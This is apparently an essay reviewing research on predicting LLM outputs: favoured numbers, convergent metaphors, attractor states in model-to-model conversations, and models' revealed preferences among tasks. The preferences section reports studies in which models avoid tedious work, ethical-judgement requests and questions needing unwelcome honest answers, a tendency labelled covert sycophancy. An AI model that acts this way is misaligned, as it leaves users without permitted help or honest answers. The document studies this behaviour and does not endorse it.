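| 1–100 | 50 (4 of 16) | 42 (13 of 33) |

Nearly all post-trained models choose the number that most base models favour, if there is one. When base models disagree, each post-trained model's answers become just as concentrated, but the favoured number differs between models. Five ranges are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a forecaster should first check whether base models agree.

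### Changing the number from inside

Huang and Liu looked for the cause of the number preference inside three Qwen models. In each, they found a single unit (one of the many numbers a layer computes) that strongly affected how often the model chose 17. They then asked for a number between 1 and 40, using prompts worded differently from those used to find the unit. Setting the unit to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2 to 77 percent in Qwen3 4B and from 15 to 95 percent in Qwen3 8B. They also tried a hundred random units with output weights of similar size, and none raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003.

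The unaltered models also show that a small change in the request can make an exact forecast wrong. Qwen3 4B strongly favoured 17 when the range was 1 to 30 but rarely chose it when the range was 1 to 40, although both ranges include 17 and neither request discouraged choosing it.

A unit that can control a model's choice need not be the reason the choice normally varies. Huang and Liu recorded the unit's value under an ordinary request and under one asking for an even spread of answers, then swapped the two values. The swap moved the answers less than 2 percent of the way towards those for the other request, by a measure based on the divergence between distributions. Other parts of the network must account for most of the difference between the two requests.

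Huang and Liu also traced how the edit that changed 17 to 15 affected the answer. The edit ended before the model processed the first digit, which was 1 in both answers, but it had changed stored intermediate results that the network used to choose the second digit. With another wording, a slightly larger edit also shifted the odds against 17, but 17 had started much further ahead of 15, and the answer didn't change.

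These experiments show how a preference can pass through the network, but not which training examples produced it. Huang and Liu say that the training origin of the preference for 17 is still unknown. Even a complete map of the unit's connections might not reveal it, because very different training histories could produce the same connections.

### Time is a river

Different models give much more similar answers to some open-ended requests than to requests for a number. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the responses formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They argue that each model's answers are repetitive, that different models' answers are alike, and that this threatens human creativity in the long run.

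Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had a language model read all 750 responses and label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent, with some responses offering several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined 2,150 responses that the original team had collected from 43 open models. Of those, 90.2 percent used a river and only 3.3 percent used weaving.

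The second cluster was therefore mostly a mistake, but the answers are still similar. One metaphor dominates, and many rare ones make up the rest. That makes the most likely answer easier to forecast than it would be with two clusters.

The wider claim about sameness depends on how researchers measure it. A program can turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. Jiang and colleagues treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence and used responses to unrelated prompts for comparison. Because those responses are about different things, their median similarity is only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs already exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues tested for convergence exceeded 0.8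 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

Time is also an unusually favourable example, because it had the second most dominant leading idea among the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Neither team asked people for metaphors. "Time is a river" is a very old comparison, and a group of people might repeat it nearly as often as the models do. If so, the models would be reproducing a human habit more than adding a new one.

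### Where models disagree

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. For each traveller, they gave nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families a description of the person and a list of 300 American airports, and asked for the probability that the traveller would choose each destination. A model usually favoured the same destinations when asked repeatedly, but different models favoured different ones. The Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters agreed on the top destination for only 30 percent of the travellers, and the 70-billion and 8-billion models agreed for only 5 percent.

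Huang and colleagues compared whole distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. The divergence was 0.36 to 0.50 for pairs of Llama models, and 0.13 to 0.33 when the prompt was changed. They conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt.

The evidence only partly supports this conclusion. Simple rewording had small effects, which supports it. The largest prompt effects came from changing the traveller's age or departure airport, but these changes alter the substance of the prompt, so they are little evidence about wording. The gap between the two largest Llama models, 0.36, was also too close to the effect of changing the traveller's age, 0.33, for the study to distinguish them. When Huang and colleagues compared the Llama models on a single case, as they had for the other families,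 the gaps fell to between 0.17 and 0.33.

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the conflict with the river result. English has a stock metaphor for time, but there is no stock destination for an imagined traveller from Indianapolis. The number of options alone can't explain the difference, because there are far more possible metaphors than airports. Ansari's results also support this explanation, since the same models agreed on a number between 1 and 10 but not on one between 1 and 30.

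The method may also have added some disagreement, because writing out probabilities for hundreds of airports is harder than naming one, and models may differ in how they do it. A direct test would ask the same models both kinds of question, with and without a list of options, and would include some questions with a stock answer and some without.

Models can favour the same kind of option even when they choose different options. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models 200 possible requirements for a story, 50 each about style, events, characters and settings, and had each model choose 20. The models chose style requirements 1.78 times as often as those about events. Telling them to be creative shifted some choices from events and characters to settings but left the preference for style unchanged. The models differed more in how they chose among events,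 characters and settings than in their preference for style.

The preference for style was modest. It corresponds to about 35 percent of the choices, compared with 25 percent if the models had favoured no category. The models also differed, with GPT-4.1 choosing style 64 percent more often than Gemini did. Grouping options into categories can make prediction look easier, because merging options never moves two distributions further apart, so a forecast about categories needs its own baseline.

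### From the data or from other models

Only one of these results comes close to a forecast from the training text. Zhang and colleagues counted the names of American states in RedPajama, an open pre-training corpus, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name states with probabilities. The average of ten trials was close to the counts, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When they asked directly for a state, the model mostly gave a few names, such as California and Texas. So the counts predicted the model's stated probabilities, but not how strongly its ordinary answers would favour a few states. The stated probabilities may also have been estimates of how often people mention each state, which the model could produce without using them to choose.

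Forecasts based on other models did better in some cases. The 43 open models and the 15 commercial ones had no model in common, but both groups overwhelmingly chose a river. Anyone who had seen the first group's answers could have predicted the second group's. A forecaster might also have picked the river by counting metaphors in books, but neither team made such a count, so pointing to the river's frequency in the text still explains the result only after the fact.

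Favourite numbers from an earlier study predict models' choices well over short ranges but poorly between 1 and 100. Before Ansari's study, Coronado-Blázquez sampled six models and reported 3 and 4 as the favourites between 1 and 5, 5 and 7 between 1 and 10, and 37, 47 and 73 between 1 and 100. In Ansari's data, guessing 3 for the range 1 to 5 would have been right 30 times out of 33, and guessing 7 for 1 to 10 would have been right 28 times. For 1 to 100, the best of the three earlier favourites, 73, would have been right only 6 times. The most common favourite in that range was 42, which Coronado-Blázquez had not reported. Base models would have been an even worse guide there, because their most common favourite was 50 and post-trained models almost never choose multiples of ten.

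A forecaster can therefore be confident that a post-trained model will keep giving the same few answers, and fairly confident about some kinds of answer it will avoid. Predicting the exact answer is reasonable when many models already give the same stock answer. To find out which number between 1 and 100 or which airport a model will pick, a forecaster has to test that model with that question.

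## Where long undirected conversations settle

Mode collapse concerns single answers. In a long conversation, a slight leaning can grow, because each message becomes part of the text the model responds to next. Researchers study this by connecting two copies of the same model. A program passes each copy's message to the other as if a user had written it, and the only instruction is something like "You have complete freedom". No person takes part, so the direction of the conversation has to come from the model, the instruction or the opening message.

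Anthropic ran such conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 and described them in the system card, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness, self-awareness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to themes like cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. In one example, the copies exchange the greeting "Namaste" and then take turns writing "[Silence]" and "[Perfect stillness]". Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

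Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5 percent of the conversations, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total.

The state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 percent of these conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one that did, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude went from planning a criminal network to writing lines about a gateless gate.

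### How a small bias compounds

An attractor state is a theme or style that long conversations tend to reach from different starting points and then keep. To test for one, an experimenter can vary the opening message, repeat the conversation several times and let it continue after the theme appears.

A common explanation of the bliss state is that each copy of the model returns a slightly stronger version of the warmth it receives. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, credit this idea to Scott Alexander. His essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts with a simpler case, in which an AI repeatedly copies a picture and usually ends up with a racial caricature.

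The bias in each message can be much smaller than its eventual effect. Suppose each message keeps 95 percent of the previous message's warmth and adds 0.5 on some scale:

$$w_{t+1} = 0.95\,w_t + 0.5$$

The warmth levels off at 10, which is twenty times the amount each message adds. After 30 messages, a conversation that starts at 0 reaches 7.9, and one that starts at 20 falls to 12.1. In either case, the first reply shifts the warmth by only 0.5.

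The same reasoning applies to a theme that is either present or absent. Let $a$ be the probability that a conversation outside the theme enters it on a given turn, and $b$ the probability that a conversation inside the theme leaves it. If all conversations start outside, the share inside after $n$ turns is

$$s_n = \frac{a}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^n\right]$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.01$, 5 percent of conversations are on the theme after one turn, 70 percent after 30 turns and 83 percent in the long run.

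This formula doesn't include the theme's frequency in the training text, so a theme that fills one document in a million would still occupy 83 percent of conversations if it had the same two probabilities. Frequency probably affects how often conversations enter the theme, but it may have little effect on how often they leave. People rarely change the subject abruptly after dozens of messages about it, so a model that has learned to continue human text would also tend to stay on the subject.

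A forecaster therefore needs to know both how likely a conversation is to enter the theme and how likely it is to leave. The probability of leaving is hard to estimate from short samples. If it were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, only half of the conversations would be on the theme in the long run, although the first replies would look the same.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison of how quickly conversations with and without a task entered the bliss state. If the chance of a first entry was the same on every turn, it was about 0.3 percent per turn for conversations with a task, 13 percent of which entered within 50 turns. For more than half of the free conversations to enter within 30 turns, the chance must have been at least 2.3 percent per turn. On that assumption, having a task made entry at least eight times less likely on each turn.

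A constant chance of entering the spiritual theme is too simple for the early turns, because Claude's conversations first passed through talk of consciousness and mutual thanks. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, typically before anything spiritual happened. The example above would have put 29 percent of conversations in the theme by then. A model in which conversations pass through several stages in order would put fewer there early on, and could still end with most of them in the theme.

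These early endings also bear on whether Claude prefers the bliss state. When shown transcripts of the conversations, Claude said they were joyous, if it has experiences at all, and concluded that they should continue. But the copies that could stop did so before reaching that state, so there is little sign that they were aiming for it. In a discussion of the February 2026 forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, one commenter compared such endpoints to finishing a bowl of crisps, which someone may do because each crisp is easy to take, not because they wanted to eat them all.

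### Engineering, lawsuits and silence

Other models settle on different subjects. In the post's experiments, two copies of a model received an open instruction such as "talk about anything" and talked for 30 turns. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 settled into engineering, and in one conversation they exchanged numbered drafts of a "Growth Contract". When a commenter tried the same with GPT-4o, the copies wrote longer and longer plans for consulting stakeholders about AI in schools. A model's endpoint can also depend on its partner. In another conversation included in the discussion, GPT-4o talked with a partner that played a mystical character, adopted its style, and wrote about sanctuary and stillness.

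Ko and Geiping studied this more systematically by having two copies of each model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, usually with one copy in favour and the other against. To compare conversations, they represented the meaning of each message as a list of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for the topic. They report that conversations began in a shared region and then separated, with each model ending in a region of its own. The pattern was similar when both copies had neutral roles, and when they repeated some debates with different random seeds.

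Their main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it seems. It takes the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, and divides it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. All the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and Ko and Geiping count any score above 1 as separation. But if $W$ is the spread of a set of endpoints and $\mu$ is its centre, the average squared distance between two sets is always

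$$d^2(A,B) = W_A + W_B + \|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

This divided by $W_A$ is always at least 1. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

The differences in style are more convincing. Another model rated each message from 0 to 1 on several traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for comments about the conversation itself, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.12. Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12 for agreement, while Nvidia's Nemotron averaged 0.84. When different models talked to each other, their endpoints were on average 24 percent closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku's endpoints moved least, and it made its partners comment more on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano's endpoints moved most.

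Ko and Geiping also asked the models after every turn how much they agreed with the statement under discussion. Copies with neutral roles settled at a level of agreement that differed between models, rather than simply growing more extreme. So a bias can accumulate and then level off, as in the warmth example.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the bliss state. They had each of seven models hold five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. Every conversation opened with "Hello!", and the researchers told the models to explore any direction "that calls to you" and to engage authentically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each transcript to one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, spiritual convergence and symbolic compression, as bliss.

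Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. In one conversation, the two copies of Grok followed an imaginary lawsuit about a flood through hearings, appeals and sanctions. GPT-4.1 nano wrote a creation myth in one of its conversations and then discussed how to format it as a PDF. The split between models is not perfect. Of the 30 conversations the study used in its surveys, 21 reached bliss, and at least one of those came from a model other than the first four.

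The results fit poorly with Lopez-Sola and colleagues' suggestion that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model or prompt. Three of the seven models mostly did not reach it, and the opening mattered a great deal for at least one of the others, DeepSeek. It reached bliss in all five conversations that began with "Hello!" but in none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem, although the instruction was the same. It also did not reach bliss in two conversations where it had the role of a tax accountant, who in one of them helped clients evade taxes. The samples are small, but conversations seem to reach the state from a limited range of openings.

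Newer Claude models have developed different endpoints. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports on 200 conversations for each of seven models. It gives these as the most notable endings:

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Bliss | 32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Single emoji | about 65% |
| Opus 4.6 | Single emoji | 57% |
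| Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji | 66% |
| Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

According to the summary, bliss disappears from version 4.5 onward, but Lopez-Sola and colleagues found it in Sonnet 4.5. That model was not among the summary's seven, and the two definitions of bliss differ. The summary describes bliss as affirmations in capital letters with infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, which would exclude many quiet, meditative endings. In both sources, Haiku 4.5 conversations mostly end in something other than bliss.

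### Directing one model's attention to itself

A second copy of the model may not be necessary. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told single models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked each model what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. They tested seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, with 50 trials for each model and condition.

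After this instruction, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an experience in 66 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96 percent, and the other five models in every trial. Six of the seven models almost never reported one after writing about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept, or when given only the final question. The seventh, Claude Opus 4, reported an experience in every trial with the question alone, in 82 percent after writing about Rome, and in 22 percent after writing about consciousness.

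The researchers also asked the models to describe their current state in five adjectives and measured how similar the descriptions were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.657 after the self-referential instruction, 0.628 after writing about Roman history, 0.603 with no preparation and 0.587 after writing about consciousness. Berg and colleagues interpret the greater similarity after the self-referential instruction as a possible shared attractor, because the model families were trained differently.

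The difference is small, particularly compared with Roman history. The p-values are extremely low because 9,591 pairs were treated as independent observations, even though they come from only 139 descriptions. Some pairs also come from the same model, so the average doesn't isolate agreement between families. An instruction to focus on focus already suggests adjectives about attention. The experiment shows that a short instruction can produce similar language in different models, but it doesn't test whether a conversation returns to that language from different starting points.

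### Corpus, agreeableness and interest in AI minds

The spiritual vocabulary almost certainly comes from human text, but this doesn't explain why some conversations end on spiritual themes when most text isn't about spirituality.

The training corpus may be enough to explain where these conversations settle, because people who discuss consciousness in increasingly warm terms tend to arrive at spirituality. If so, base models should drift toward spirituality too, and models trained on similar text should end in similar places. If the cause is agreeableness learned in post-training, base models should lack the escalating praise, and less agreeable assistants should not drift toward spirituality. If post-training gave some models an interest in questions about AI minds, base models should raise those questions less often, and the endpoint should vary with each developer's post-training.

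The variety of endpoints suggests that the pre-training corpus doesn't fully explain them. Lopez-Sola and colleagues note that their models share pre-training corpora and broadly similar post-training recipes, yet some models' conversations settled on bliss and Grok's settled on a flood lawsuit. Successive Claude models presumably share even more of their training text. However, outsiders can't check how similar these corpora are.

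Agreeableness explains part of the pattern. Grok 4.1 was the least agreeable model in Ko and Geiping's debates, and its successor mostly did not reach bliss. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 were among the models that most encouraged flattery in their partners, and relatives of both reached bliss in the other study. But an agreeable partner will encourage almost any theme, so agreeableness can explain why a theme grows but not why the models arrive at that theme. Copies of GPT-4o, for example, enthusiastically extended each other's school plans without becoming spiritual.

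An interest in its own mind may have influenced where Claude Opus 4's conversations settled. It was the only model in Berg and colleagues' study that regularly reported experience without the special instruction, so its conversations would easily turn to the subject. Anthropic says it didn't intentionally train the model to behave like this, though training for something else could have had this side effect. The other models' conversations seem to settle in a similar way without such an interest. In an example from Qwen3 235B, the copies begin with human connection and end with lines like "Forever in the quiet". One of DeepSeek's conversations starts with entropy and stars.

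Most plausibly, human text supplies several possible endpoints, and post-training changes how easily a conversation enters and leaves each one. This explanation fits the different endpoints, but it could also fit almost any other endpoint after the fact.

### What base models add

Conversations between base models would help separate these explanations, but the evidence so far is mostly indirect. Berg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which a base model with 52 billion parameters agreed with statements such as "I have phenomenal consciousness" about as consistently as a fine-tuned version did. A model can therefore be ready to claim consciousness before post-training, which makes the first step towards bliss easier to explain from the pretraining data. However, agreeing with a statement is very different from bringing up the subject and continuing to discuss it for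 30 turns.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B, but only on a survey about the world. The base version answered within the human range on whether the world is safe, good and alive (in the sense of having intentions). The post-trained version scored lower on all three. If anything, this is evidence against post-training as a source of mystical beliefs. But survey answers seem to be a poor guide to where a conversation will end. Among the eight models in the main survey, DeepSeek V4 Flash was the least inclined to describe the world as alive and Qwen3 235B was the most inclined, yet both reached bliss in conversation.

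*models have some pretty funny attractor states* came closer to a direct test by running conversations with partly trained versions of OLMo. Early in fine-tuning, the conversations ended in text much like base-model output, with long runs of repeated tokens, and they seemed to the author to become more coherent later. If base models do end in bare repetition, the corpus alone doesn't lead to bliss. But the repetition could also occur because the model has not yet learned to take turns, in which case it is little evidence of which subjects the model would favour.

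A commenter measured how repetitive the conversations were by compressing the files, since repetitive text shrinks more. For OLMo 2 32B, the compression factor was 20 after fine-tuning on examples, 17 after preference tuning and 15 for the final model, which fits the author's impression. For Olmo 3 7B, the factor rose during fine-tuning, from 22 at step 1,000 to 46 at step 43,000, which conflicts with it. Four files from what seems to be the same 32-billion-parameter checkpoint ranged from 17 to 54, so the measure is too noisy to confirm or refute the impression.

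A better test would give a base model the opening of a transcript and have it write both speakers' turns. One version would label the speakers as two AIs and another as two strangers, because the labels suggest different subjects. Repeating both versions after each stage of post-training would show which stage changes the chance of entering a theme and which changes the chance of leaving it.

### Predicting an endpoint in advance

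Anthropic called the bliss state unexpected, even though it knew the model's training data better than any outsider could. Its system card links to users' posts about similar behaviour in other Claude models, so someone who followed those posts might have predicted the state better from those models than from the training data. Even so, a forecaster who expected every later Claude model to end in bliss would have been right about Sonnet 4.5 but wrong about Haiku 4.5.

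The general style may be easier to predict. According to Ko and Geiping, Lu and colleagues found that models drift along the Assistant Axis in long conversations, particularly when they reflect on themselves. The poetry and silence of the bliss state fit the ghosts and bards at the far end of that axis better than a consultant. But this resemblance was noticed only after the bliss state was known, and a forecast based on the axis would have missed GPT-5.2's contracts.

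Researchers can also register predictions before an experiment, as Qian (2026) did in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* with two quantitative predictions about small economies of Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Agents in an economy have something to gain or lose, so the study doesn't directly concern free conversation, but the same procedure would work there.

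A researcher could forecast where a free conversation will settle by running a short trial of the model itself. Suppose the model has the 5 percent chance of entering a theme and 1 percent chance of leaving it on each turn used earlier, and the researcher runs 200 conversations of ten turns. About 385 of the 2,000 turns would begin inside the theme, with about four exits expected. The trial could easily produce two or six exits by chance, which would put the estimated long-run share of turns in the theme at roughly 91 or 77 percent instead of 83. The forecast would still be useful, provided the theme appears within ten turns. In Claude Opus 4's conversations it might not have, since those that ended after about seven turns typically contained only philosophy and thanks.

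## What models choose to do when they may choose

Researchers can also offer a model many pairs of tasks and let it pick one from each, to learn what it tends to choose. This measures stated preferences if the model only says which task it would prefer, but revealed preferences if it then has to do the task it picked. A revealed preference here means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another.

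### Turning paired choices into scores

The usual method works like a chess rating. The Bradley–Terry model, which also turns raters' comparisons into rewards, gives each option $i$ a score $\beta_i$. The difference between two scores determines how often one option beats the other:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A program finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Multiplying them by $400/\ln 10$ converts them to Elo points, the scale that chess players use:

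$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

An option 600 points above another has odds of $10^{1.5}$, or about 32 to 1, so it wins about 97 percent of their pairings. With a gap of 200 points, it wins about 76 percent.

The scores place all the options on a single scale, but a model's choices may not fit one. Suppose a model picks A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four. Each gap is then 191 points, and the model should pick A over C with odds of 9 to 1. If it usually picks C over A, the three preferences form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

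Many models also tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Wang and colleagues, in *AI Revealed Preferences*, handled this by adding a position term $\alpha$ to the difference in scores:

$$P(\text{first option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_{\text{first}}-\beta_{\text{second}}+\alpha)}}$$

Position bias can be larger than any preference. When choosing between work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first one listed by 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1. Suppose it also prefers one assignment to another by 600 points. That preference alone would lead it to pick the preferred assignment 97 percent of the time. Because of the bias, it will pick that assignment nearly every time it is listed first but only 11 percent of the time when it is listed second, which makes 55 percent overall if both orders are equally common. A forecaster would therefore do better knowing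 the order of the options than knowing this model's preferences. The bias is smaller in models that can reason before answering, averaging 101 points on these assignments compared with 417 for the others.

### Tedium, leisure and unwelcome truths

Wang and colleagues' study, published in August 2026, covers 20 models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three experiments, a model wrote A or B on the first line of its reply and then started on the option it had named.

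The first experiment offered models a choice between a short version of a job and a long version twice the size. Three of the jobs were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals), and the others were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For most jobs, the choices ranged from 5 items versus 10 to 80 items versus 160. A model that merely favoured short replies would pick the short version of every job, so the researchers compared tedious and creative jobs that needed replies of the same length.

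Models usually picked the short version more often when the job was tedious, and the difference tended to be larger in more capable models. This trend was strong among the nine models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83) but uncertain among the nine that never do (0.58, p = 0.10). Among the reasoning models, the more capable ones chose both shorter tedious jobs and longer creative ones.

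Wang and colleagues find this surprising because users want to hand over tedious work and developers often reward models for doing it. But such rewards could favour the short version. A model that converts each temperature correctly 99 percent of the time will get all 80 right in 45 percent of attempts and all 160 right in 20 percent, whereas a list of metaphors has no wrong answers. A model trained to get everything right might therefore learn to choose the task with fewer chances for error. Repeating the experiment with a calculator would help show whether the aversion remains when mistakes are unlikely.

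The second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and 20 invented ones that the researchers called leisure questions. To make these, they let models write freely, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent a casually worded question that each piece could have answered. For example, an essay about the hidden complexity of fungi led to a question about what makes fungi so special.

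Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all the other categories, often by hundreds of points. Requests to explain a concept came next, then troubleshooting. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements had strongly negative scores in all 20 models. A model's highest and lowest categories were typically more than 600 points apart.

This result is useful to a forecaster because it shows that what models write when almost nothing constrains them helps predict what they pick from a list. It is weaker evidence that models have a taste for leisure, for two reasons. The question about fungi is also a request to explain a concept, which was the next most popular category, and it was written by a language model, while people wrote the other questions. A fairer comparison would include questions invented in the same way from ordinary helpful answers.

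Wang and colleagues then used 514 questions to look for features that cut across the categories. Each model labelled the questions itself, and the researchers estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The table gives four of these effects, averaged over the models, as the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise identical one without it.

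| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of picking it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |

The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy. They think training on human ratings once taught models to praise users effusively. Today's models no longer do that, but the same tendency may survive as a preference for questions they can answer honestly without saying anything unwelcome. The experiment supports only part of this. A model had to leave one of the two questions unanswered, so avoiding the awkward one doesn't show that it would avoid the truth if a user asked only that question.

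The third experiment used 180 assignments from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations. Assignments from professional, scientific and technical services scored highest, while those from real estate, retail and finance scored below average. The models agreed less on these assignments than on the questions, with a median rank correlation between two models of 0.53 for the nine sectors of work, compared with 0.79 for the ten categories of question. Several pairs showed no agreement. Other models' preferences therefore predict a new model's choice of jobs poorly, though they predict its choice of questions fairly well.

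Whether these choices count as revealed preferences is debatable. Economists trust people's choices more than their words because people who choose badly have to live with the result. Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the chosen task plays the same role for a model. This is true only if some tasks are worse for the model than others, and nobody knows whether they are. The requirement does make the experiment more like ordinary use, where a model has to carry out the tasks it takes on.

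More capable models also chose more consistently on the Quora questions, with fewer cycles and stronger preferences. On the work assignments, cycles also declined with capability, but this decline mostly disappeared when the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias (a correlation of −0.25 among 13 models, with p = 0.42). The researchers prefer to include those models because they consider inconsistent choices incoherent whatever the cause. Including them is reasonable for forecasting choices, but the resulting decline doesn't show that more capable models have better-ordered preferences about the work. A model that always takes the first option will produce cycles even if it has a clear underlying ranking.

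### Free time with and without tools

In the first setting without listed options, each model wrote 20 pieces when invited to write about anything, in any format and style. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 pieces contemplative, 19 whimsical and 17 lyrical. The subjects varied much more. Memory was the most common (38 pieces), followed by attention (28). Silence and stillness were also popular, as they are in some of the attractor states that long conversations reach. Always guessing "contemplative" would have correctly predicted the tone of 84 percent of the pieces, but always guessing "memory" would have correctly predicted the subject of fewer than 10 percent.

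In the second setting, each model had 20 sessions of up to ten turns with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and stopped early. More capable models used more tools and covered more subjects in a session.

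Wang and colleagues conclude that models converge when they write and diverge when they have tools, but the two conditions also differed in other ways. The models were told they had free time only when they had tools, and the researchers measured the results differently. Llama labelled the essays by tone and theme, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the sessions by type of activity. Essays on memory and on imperfection look alike when compared by tone but different when compared by subject. Some of the divergence also comes from ability, since a model that can't reliably run a program won't choose to draw fractals with code.

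A forecaster who thinks of the Assistant as a character can explain the fractals as what a hobby programmer would make with an idle terminal. But a text adventure or a list of prime numbers would have fitted that character equally well, and a hobby programmer's tastes don't explain GPT 5.4's interest in astronomy news.

### Whether the preferences come from training

Wang and colleagues describe many of the preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers had no obvious reason to teach models to avoid tedious work, to prefer abstract reflection to fixing someone's computer, or to rank real estate below scientific services. The researchers even compare the results to individual people's private preferences.

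However, a preference that nobody intended can still come from the training data. Human text contains many complaints about dull work and little enthusiasm for routine tasks such as converting temperatures. The experiment with stories about spreadsheets showed that a character's body language alone can change which task a model picks. Rewards can also have side effects, such as the possible link between correct answers and shorter jobs. If covert sycophancy explains the avoidance, that too comes from training, through human ratings.

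Testing base models would help separate these possibilities. Wang and colleagues tested none, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't tell which preferences come from pre-training. They say they lacked access, but Meta has published the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison is possible for at least one of the 20 models. A researcher could have the base model continue a story in which a worker picks one of two jobs, and count how often the worker avoids the tedious one. Testing one small model wouldn't settle the question, because the aversion to tedium tends to be strongest in the most capable models, whose developers rarely publish the base versions.

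The evidence supports the claim that developers didn't intend these preferences, but it doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen them. Someone who expected models to resemble people might well have predicted the aversion to tedium. It is harder to see why anyone would have predicted that real estate would rank low.

### Preferences about the state of the world

Much of this work follows *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), an earlier study of stated preferences. The researchers described two outcomes to a model and asked which it preferred. The outcomes ranged from a 10 percent fall in global poverty to the model receiving a kayak. The researchers fitted a score, or utility, to each outcome. More capable models made stronger and more coherent choices, and the researchers argued that utility functions can describe such preferences.

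Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its remaining choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent and a minimum of 88.9 percent. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post that seems to describe the same study, calls most of the preferences sensible. The models favoured saving more lives over fewer, and human lives over animal ones. But they also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians. Mazeika and colleagues' method had produced similar rankings before, and according to the post, presumably nobody trained them in on purpose.

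The forecast achieves an excellent 94 percent accuracy by using the model's answers to similar questions. A forecaster can use this method to predict the next answer after testing the model, but not to predict the ranking from the training data.

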